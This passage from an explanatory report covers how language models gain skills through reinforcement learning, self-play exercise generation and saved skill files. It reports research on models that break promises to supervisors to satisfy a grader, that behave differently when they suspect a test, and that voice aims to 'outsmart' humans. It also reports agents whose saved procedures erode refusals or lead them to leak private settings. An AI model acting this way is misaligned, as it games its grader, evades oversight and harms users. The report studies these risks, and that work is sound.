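It is less clear how much of this was due to a more skilled model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI concluded that the clear advance was in writing exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of vulnerabilities, rather than in finding the vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage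 credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

### The attack on HAWK

The flaws found through Project Glasswing were programmers' mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the model had also found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. The main one was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm that a message or website is authentic. An international team, including researchers at Leiden University, had designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

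Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version of the scheme, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography. He or she mostly gave advice on project management.

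A second result shows how easily a tester could have missed the skill. Another researcher asked the model to improve on the best known attack against a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. In the first runs, the model reported that there was nothing to find. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, then sent a few more encouraging messages over the following days, none of which contained any cryptography. The model produced an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best. The attack took a week to discover, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct.

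### Do skills appear suddenly?

Anthropic says that a year before these results, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. For example, the small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic, but the score jumped at 13 billion weights. If skills appear this way, we can't learn much about what a larger model will do from testing a small one.

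Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how performance is measured. Many tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
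|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises modestly here, while success on the whole task grows more than fivefold. The effect is stronger on longer tasks. With fifty steps, 95% accuracy per step gives only 8% success, and 99% gives about 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

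Writing an exploit is also all or nothing. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. The gap was far smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. The two tests measure different things, so the comparison proves little, but steady gains on many small steps would produce this pattern. The sudden jump is still what matters to defenders, even if the progress behind it was gradual, because an exploit that nearly works does no harm.

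Later research found that changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models stay at chance level until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Other jumps can be forecast. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave weaker models extra training on tasks they couldn't yet do, and used the results to estimate when stronger models would be able to do those tasks without it. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing.

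The security skill was partly predictable too. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good at writing exploits would have arrived around November 2026. Defenders who had followed the trend would have known roughly what was coming but expected more time to prepare.

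### Habits that arise the same way

Training can also produce habits nobody wanted. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one that does whatever it thinks the grader will reward, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

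Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that built up its abilities without any safety training. They made two versions of each checkpoint and trained both on invented documents. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training because the model might have disbelieved these claims or recognized a test if the claims had only appeared in the prompt. Each version then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

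| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. In 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though the size of the increase varied. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever it read.

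These checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the public version of o3. The habit also may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

Why would training on ordinary tasks teach a model to please its grader? One explanation borrows from population genetics: behaviors that earn more reward become more common, as genes do when they help an animal reproduce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a language model's developers used this idea to predict which behaviors would spread. Let $\pi$ be the share of attempts that show a behavior, and $g$ its advantage, meaning how far its rewards sit above those of the alternatives. In a replicator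 equation, the kind of formula the developers used, the log-odds of the behavior rise in proportion to its advantage:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\propto\; g$$

Gradual change can also look sudden when a behavior starts out rare. With a constant advantage, a behavior takes about as long to grow from 0.01% of attempts to 1% as it does from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%. A tester who samples a few hundred attempts would probably see nothing for most of the first period, then see the behavior spread to nearly all attempts. The developers used their predictions to suppress unwanted habits such as needless formatting, but they first had to know which habits to count.

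Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at several AI companies and safety organizations, presents a general mathematical framework for why traits spread in training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If a training run has a hundred kinds of exercise, a trick that works only on spreadsheets earns reward in one of them, while working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all of them, so training strengthens the second strategy far more often. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was varied enough.

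This is a problem for developers, who usually correct a bad shortcut by varying the model's training so that the shortcut fails on some tasks. That doesn't help if the shortcut works on all of them. Useful general skills would also spread because they work across tasks. Tracing exactly how a program can go wrong helps with almost any coding exercise, which may be how Mythos Preview became so good at security without anyone making security a goal.

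### Does a by-product count as autonomous skill acquisition?

Mythos Preview never chose to study security, whereas GPT-4 picked each thing that Voyager tried to learn. People set Mythos Preview's training tasks and decided how to score them, and the skill built up in its weights as a side effect. People also chose HAWK and AES as targets. Once it had a target, the model worked largely on its own, so it had autonomy in using the skill but not in acquiring it.

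For oversight, the distinction matters less than whether anyone knew to test for the skill. Box surfing surprised its designers, but testers were already looking for security skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested models for them since 2023, when the best could barely do beginners' tasks, and Anthropic had its own tests ready. But those tests couldn't show how far the skill went. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from one standard set, on every attempt, and a test that a model always passes can't measure how much better it has become. Testers had to try the model on real software to see how capable it was.

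They were also testing a skill that already existed. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, and announced the restricted release six weeks later. A developer that finds a dangerous skill at that stage can limit who uses the model, monitor them, or add filters, but it can no longer decide whether to create the skill. Anthropic restricted and monitored access. Rules that require testing before release also catch a skill only after it exists, and they depend on how hard the testers try. If the researcher had stopped after the first AES runs, the result would have looked clean. Anthropic acknowledged that, late in its evaluations, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

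Habits are even harder to test for than skills. A tester can push a model to show a skill, but a model that tries to satisfy its grader may behave well whenever it is tested, because the test is graded too. Højmark and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a choice between the coding style its users wanted and the one its grader preferred. In one case, the model treated the choice as a test and wrote the code the users wanted.

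## Absolute Zero: a language model that sets its own exercises

Claude Mythos Preview gained its security skill from exercises that people set, but a language model can also write its own. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it invented and then tried to solve, with a program runner to check the answers. The model got better at programming and, more surprisingly, at competition mathematics, although it had practiced only on code.

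### How the training works

Every exercise has three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. If the program reverses words, for example, the input "stop" gives "pots". The solver sees some of the parts and works out the rest, in one of three ways:

- **Deduction:** it gets the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** it gets the program and the output, and looks for an input. Any input that produces the output counts.
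- **Induction:** it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. The program must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

One model acts as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. A round of training goes like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier exercises and writes a new one, under an instruction to make it different. For deduction and abduction it writes a program and an input. For induction it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
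2. Python runs the program to find the true output. The training code throws out programs that crash or that use packages on a banned list. It runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because nobody can mark an answer that changes from run to run.
3. The solver attempts the exercises, and Python checks its answers.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and training adjusts the weights they share. Valid exercises go into a store for later rounds.

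The researchers gave the model a single starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

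If two of eight attempts are correct, the success rate is 0.25 and the proposer earns a reward of 0.75. If six are correct, it earns 0.25. It earns nothing if all eight succeed or all eight fail, since the solver has little to learn from an exercise it always or never gets right.

With eight attempts per exercise, this formula gives the proposer the highest average reward for exercises that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. One success in eight earns more, 0.875, but an exercise that hard often produces no successes at all, and then it earns nothing. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the proposer's expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$, which for $n = 8$ is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports a similar best target, around 0.2, for a related reward. As the solver improves,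 the proposer has to find harder exercises to keep the success rate near this level.

### Results against models trained on human problems

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way. The best-known result comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with seven billion weights. The table compares it with models that other groups trained by reinforcement learning on problems people had collected. Scores are average percentages on three coding tests and six mathematics tests.

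| Model | Human-made training problems | Coding | Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before training | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points higher than the best rival overall and 0.3 points higher in coding, but well below the best math-trained models in mathematics. These leads are small, and the rivals started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero's 15.2-point gain in mathematics is more convincing, because the models trained on human coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points.

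Stronger starting models gained more. The Qwen coding models gained 5.7 points overall with three billion weights, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 from training on human-made problems.

Training the model to propose good exercises contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose 7B model only to solve exercises, its overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they kept only deduction exercises, it fell to 43.3. The model proposed each exercise, but people had chosen the three kinds, and that choice affected the score more than training the model to propose exercises did.

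People also wrote the reward formula, and Python's rules determined which answers were right. What the model learned was stored in its weights, and its exercises were saved where people can inspect them. Nobody reviewed the exercises before the model trained on them, but the researchers read samples of its work and tested the finished models.

Zhao and colleagues found several worrying passages in the Llama model's reasoning. In one, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such training still needs oversight. The passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal. It came from one of the least capable models they trained, they don't report how often such text appeared, and the proposer's job is to write puzzles that a machine usually fails to solve. But it does show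 that a system can produce disturbing reasoning while its exercises contain only harmless code, so checking the exercises isn't enough.

### From R-Zero to theorem proving

A program runner can mark only exercises with a definite answer that a computer can work out. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published later in 2025, does not use a program runner. Its proposer writes mathematics questions, its solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero uses two separately trained copies of the same model, which worked better than having one model play both roles. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer loses reward for repeating itself.

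Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, kept the majority vote but gave the solver a tool for running code. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the main part of the proposer's reward is

$$R_{\text{unc}} = 1 - 2\,|\hat p - 0.5|$$

If the solver answers a question ten times, the proposer gets the full reward of 1 when five answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and nothing when all ten do. It also gets a bonus for questions that lead the solver to use its tool. Training can reward a mistake, because the majority answer may be wrong. Xia and colleagues reduce this risk by training less strongly on questions where agreement is low.

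They also ran all three methods on the same starting models. These are average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| No further training, with a code tool | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Agent0 | 52.5 | 58.2 |

Agent0 gained nine points on the larger model. When Absolute Zero was applied to that model, it did slightly worse in mathematics than the untrained version with a code tool, so some of the apparent benefit of self-training could have come from letting the model run code.

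Agent0's questions got harder over three rounds. The first-round solver passed 64% of the first round's questions but only 51% of the third's. Agent0's score with the larger model rose from 55.1 to 56.5 to 58.2 over the same rounds. Three rounds is a short run, though, and *SPADE* notes that R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds.

The strongest long-run result of 2026 comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,323 math problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For each unsolved problem, a proposer writes an easier, related one, and the solver attempts both. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and cleanly stated the new problem is. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a measure of difficulty much like the one in Absolute Zero.

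After 200 rounds, the solver, with seven billion weights, had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had generated about 6.3 million proofs to the large one's 13,000 or so and was scored on the same problems it trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison. Self-play passed that method's projected ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own projected ceiling was 7% higher.

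This longer run involved more human direction. People chose the target problems, and during a long test run the researchers read the proposer's output and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the faults they found.

*SCOPE* (2026), by Kwan, Gema and colleagues, extends self-play to tasks with no single right answer. A proposer writes tasks based on documents, and an unchanging copy of the original model writes a marking scheme for each task and grades the answers. Three models with seven or eight billion weights improved by up to 10.4 points on eight tests, and matched or beat models trained on about 9,000 human-selected prompts. The quality of the marking schemes was the main limit. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that search agents trained without human-selected questions can also match or beat supervised ones.

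Another option is to train the judge too. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train it on pairs of answers, using how the model produced each answer to assume which is better. For example, they assume the solver's answer is better than the proposer's. This avoids training the judge on its own scores, and they credit this method with most of the lasting improvement. However, the judge then changes along with the model it grades, a complication that also arises with agents that rewrite their own code.

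### Why a model's own output can spoil it

The best-known warning about training on self-made data comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, which studied generated text rather than exercises. They trained a series of language models, each on text that the previous one had written. The models first lost rare material, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey as losing the tails of the distribution, and eventually produced nonsense.

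The cause is partly sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences that a model writes. A sample of a thousand sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it, and the next generation can lose other rare facts in the same way. Errors that one model introduces also enter the next model's training data.

Self-play should be safer because it rewards answers that pass a check instead of copying everything, but how much safer depends on the check. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two safeguards that earlier work tended to mix: a filter that decides which exercises enter training, and a reward that depends on the true answer. Using Qwen3-4B, they trained a proposer and solver to predict what Python programs print. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same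 output twice. They switched it on and off, and rewarded the solver either for correct answers or for agreeing with its own other answers.

To check that the results weren't caused by something peculiar to Python, the researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, in which every valid program outputs a single whole number. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Toy language |
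|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Correct answers | Off | 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

Chen and colleagues summarize this study as showing that training collapses by default when either safeguard fails, but the results suggest that the filter matters more. With the filter on, training worked even when the solver never learned the true answers. With it off, the Python runs collapsed whatever the reward. Programs whose output depended on rounding or on the arbitrary order of a set filled the training data, so even the "correct" answers became unreliable. In the toy language, where such programs can't exist, rewarding correct answers was enough to prevent collapse. So the training needs a check against something real, but the filter can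 provide it by running the programs.

Without a filter, a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself can score perfectly by giving the same wrong answer every time. The solver reached this point even faster when the proposer's reward used true answers. Pu and colleagues think this is because such a proposer writes cleaner exercises, which are easier for the solver to answer consistently.

Bad programs that got through the filter did damage that was easy to overlook. When 5% of them got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy barely changed. Its accuracy on the task it was training for fell from 0.651 when 20% got through to 0.004 when 40% did. Yet at 40%, its average score across several kinds of test was still slightly above where it had started, so a developer who watched only that average would have thought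 the training was going well.

Filtering couldn't sustain the improvement indefinitely either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's exercises were usable, and the solver had mostly run out of new material. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding exercises from outside. Their experiments cover one small model and narrow tasks, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems.

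### How the exercises become narrow

A proposer can keep earning rewards without teaching the solver anything. Suppose it writes programs that scramble a number thoroughly and print a result from 0 to 3. These exercises are valid, so the filter accepts them, but the solver can only guess. It's right a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that earns the proposer the highest reward. According to the study of self-play for software agents, a sufficiently clever proposer has several strategies for earning rewards without teaching the solver, and at least one of them, a "tunnel-vision" strategy, also applies to Absolute Zero.

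Proposers have already drifted this way. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the share of new problems whose conclusion was a chain of alternatives ("this or that or the other") rose to over 80%. These problems were long and hard but didn't help the solver with the real ones. Lean could check whether a proof was correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, with related theorems linked. In a mathematical model with an idealized prover, they prove that if the network is well connected, a proposer that moves through it at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. They also propose a measure of variety in response to the same drift toward artificially complicated theorems.

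*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that nearly all of the narrowing takes place between the first and second rounds, so a remedy that begins later may come too late. The paper tests a method that blocks a changing set of words from the proposer's vocabulary, which forces the proposer to phrase and build questions differently. This raised the rate of novel questions by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, a proposer stuck on one kind of puzzle is no longer open-ended, even if it never repeats a puzzle.

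### Which evaluators can support self-improvement

The ranking of evaluators by Chen and colleagues has four levels:

1. **Proof checkers** and similar formal tools, which never accept a false proof if they work correctly.
2. **Running the program**, through tests or benchmarks. This is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. **Learned judges**, including language models that grade answers. They can't be better than their own understanding, and a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.
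4. **The model's own signals**, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, which are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

They say the systems with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement use evaluators near the top, but they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind systems that discover new algorithms, rely on evaluators from the top two levels. The 200 rounds of theorem proving also fit this pattern.

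*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) offers more direct evidence about the bottom level. It compares rewards based on a model's own answers with rewards based on true answers. Training on the majority vote among the model's answers matched or beat training on true answers at first, then collapsed. The pattern held across five such methods, even after the researchers tuned the main settings of each. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem: rewards tied to confidence are highest for the mistakes that a model is surest about. They also cite a study in which models criticized their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round restored progress.

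Some results don't fit the ranking. R-Zero, which relies on majority votes, beat Absolute Zero, which relies on a program runner, in the mathematics comparison above, though R-Zero practiced on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on code. Pu and colleagues got good results from agreement once they filtered the exercises, but their runs lasted at most 700 steps and may have ended before a later collapse. Chen and colleagues report that a model trained to write code improved and then collapsed even though its reward was fully checkable. The ranking is probably a better guide to how long a system can keep improving than to how much it gains in the first few rounds.

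Nobody yet knows how little outside checking a self-improving system needs, which leaves any argument about runaway growth uncertain. The question is hardest for tasks such as choosing a research direction, which have no reliable evaluator.

### New skills or latent ones?

A model that improves without human-made problems might be learning something new, or it might be getting better at using what it had already learned from human text. Researchers disagree about which of these happens during reinforcement learning.

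The main experiment on the skeptical side is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Absolute Zero. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, it has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful without expanding the set of problems it can solve.

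The early success of majority voting supports the same conclusion. A vote among a model's own answers contains no outside information about which is right, so training on it can only strengthen what the model already tends to do. Absolute Zero also brought the general-purpose 7B model only to a level that existing methods had already reached. The version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions scored 46.7 overall, and Absolute Zero's version scored 46.8, though it is impressive that it did so without curated problems.

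On the other side, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on a wide range of tasks for much longer than usual. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. People supplied the problems, so the result concerns reinforcement learning in general. The nearest equivalent for self-play is the theorem-proving experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which self-play solved more problems than generating many proofs from a model without training it.

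Self-play can create skills from nothing in some settings. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, started with random play and no human games, so it had no latent knowledge of Go to draw out. But the rules of Go gave it a perfect evaluator and an endless supply of worthwhile opponents. Language models start with far more knowledge, and nothing guarantees that the exercises they write are worth doing.

Part of the disagreement is about what "skill" means. If it means getting a result reliably, a model whose success rate rises from 2% to 60% has gained one. But it matters to a tester whether the model had the ability before training. Someone who gives the original model a few hundred attempts at a dangerous task will probably find an ability that works 2% of the time before training strengthens it. That test would miss an ability that the model develops only by working through its own exercises.

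## Skill libraries: agents that save what they learn at work

Absolute Zero's model stored what it learned in its weights, where nobody can read it. Most agents that do office work or programming can't change their weights, but they can save a procedure as a file after a task and load it when a similar task comes up, much as Voyager did in Minecraft.

### A skill file and how an agent writes one

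A skill is usually a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions for a kind of task. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January. A typical instruction file is about two pages long, and 60% of the skills they could download consist of only that file.

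People write skills for agents, but some agents also write their own. One is Hermes, from the company Nous Research. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, describe its cycle:

1. Each session begins with a list of the saved skills, showing only their names and descriptions. If one looks relevant, the model opens the full file.
2. While Hermes works, a counter tracks its rounds of tool use. By default, ten rounds trigger a review once Hermes has finished its answer.
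3. The review is a second run of the model, in the background, that can edit only memory and skills. Its instructions are to improve the skill it was using if possible, then a broader one, and to create a new skill only as a last resort.
4. The new or edited skill is on the list the next time Hermes starts.

People choose the tasks, but Hermes decides what to keep and can use a saved file without a person approving it first. The review follows any finished turn, whether or not the task succeeded, so Hermes can save a procedure that produced poor work.

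*PAST-Bench* (2026) gives an example from a help desk. An extended version of Hermes saved a skill for cases in which at least three people report trouble with the same group of servers within two hours. The steps were to group the reports, verify the problem, tag the tickets and set their priority. When similar reports came in about a new product, the agent found the skill, read three tickets and marked them all urgent, as parts of one incident. The standard version had saved nothing and had been told not to make up a procedure, so it produced no answer.

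Agents often keep revising a skill once they have one. In *MerchantBench* (2026), the Hermes agent ran a simulated online shop with eight models and wrote a skill for the job in 17 of 24 runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote one in all three runs, revised it 9, 15 and 7 times, and used it 17, 10 and 13 times. The skills varied widely in quality, from rules the agent had revised in light of evidence to piles of duplicated notes.

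### Do saved skills help?

The first version of SkillsBench, published by Li and colleagues in February 2026, tested seven combinations of agent and model on 84 tasks that were automatically graded as pass or fail. Human-written skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, to 40.6%. They added 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, and they made results worse on 16 tasks. Skills that the models wrote for themselves gave no measurable gain; the average success rate was 1.3 points lower than with no skills.

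The test favored the human-written skills because Li and colleagues picked them from the best quarter of those available and rejected tasks that agents could do without guidance. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the benefit dropped substantially when agents had to find the right skills among 34,000.

The models' own skills were at a disadvantage for a different reason. Each model had to write them before it attempted the task, so it could include only what it already knew. It often produced vague advice such as "use pandas for data processing" (pandas is a common programming library) without the details that would have helped. In a later version of the benchmark, one session wrote the skills and a second, fresh session used them. Scores were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill, although Li and colleagues note that some of the drop may have occurred because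 the second session failed to find the skills. These results show that models are bad at writing instructions in advance, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn from work it has done.

### Learning to write better skills

One approach is to train the model for the job. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model with seven billion weights to choose skills, use them and write new ones. The only outside signal is the result $r$, which is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Each skill $s$ has a score $U(s)$, which moves a little toward the latest result whenever the model's search turns that skill up:

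$$U(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,U(s)+\alpha\,r$$

After each attempt, the model writes a new skill and receives a reward for it:

$$R_{\text{write}} = r-\hat U$$

Here $\hat U$ is the highest score among the skills the model's search found. If the best skill scores 0.7, the model earns 0.3 for what it writes after a success and loses 0.7 after a failure. If the best scores 0.2, it earns 0.8 after a success. The model therefore gains most by writing up successes on tasks where its search found only low-scoring skills. Only skills from successful attempts enter the library.

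On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Skill1 succeeded 97.5% of the time. The best earlier method with a skill library reached 94.9%, and the best reinforcement learning method without one reached 90.8%. On WebShop, a shopping simulation, the corresponding figures were 82.9%, 82.3% and 72.8%. The lead over earlier skill libraries is small, and because training also changed the model's weights, the skill files can't account for all of Skill1's performance.

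Another approach revises a skill after each failure without changing the model's weights. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge checks whether the agent followed, ignored or never needed each instruction in the skill. An instruction the agent followed and still failed may be wrong, while one it ignored may be poorly worded. In the paper's example, a skill called for a total in US dollars, but the agent left it in euros because all the orders were in euros. The revised instruction requires the agent to convert the total even when all the orders share one currency.

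The table shows how many of 207 tasks each model solved.

| Model | No skill | First draft of its own skill | After up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

The first drafts barely helped, as in SkillsBench, but the revisions helped a great deal. However, Tan and colleagues revised and tested each skill on the same task, and every revision gave the agent another attempt. Their result shows that an agent that is told whether it passed can repair a procedure for a job it will do again, but not that the procedure would help with a new job.

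Without such a check, saving skills may achieve nothing. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Hermes was given 175 tasks a second time, at three effort settings, and loaded a saved skill nearly every time. Keeping its skills and memory neither helped nor hurt measurably, but it did change how the agent worked. At low effort, Hermes used its code tool 2.7 times per task, compared with 15.4 times when it kept nothing.

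### Less safe with no attacker

A procedure can also work well and be unsafe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learned bad behavior from their own experience. One coding agent worked through a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it drew from them. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. Afterward, given the saved strategies, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests on which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights hadn't changed. Telling the agent to treat its saved strategies as reference material and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

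In another test, agents made a small tool for a harmless job and then faced a similar job where security mattered. For example, a tool that unpacks archives may work well until it gets an archive designed to write files where it shouldn't. Across 25 such cases, eight leading models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without the necessary checks.

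Shao and colleagues also followed two systems over time, one that learned by changing its weights and one that learned by adding to its memory. The first, Absolute Zero, trained on exercises it made itself, and its score on a safety test fell gradually over 200 steps. They found that safety declined even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful that could be removed. Extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

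The second was a simulated customer-service agent that saved its past conversations and the ratings it got for them. Its behavior was good until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, this happened because between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. An overseer could find and delete that record, unlike a lesson stored in the weights.

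### Harm that travels in a skill file

The same properties make a skill easy to share. A skill is a short text that works in any compatible agent, even one that runs on another company's model, whereas a change in weights is specific to one model and can only be shared by copying that model or at least the changed part. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent can edit its harness as easily as a person can, so a skill can change without human involvement.

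*Practice Makes Unsafe* tests whether a saved skill can cause harm in later tasks. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard setup. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project, and the agent follows the skill and sends the settings out. The second request was harmless, and the agent would have handled it safely without the saved skill.

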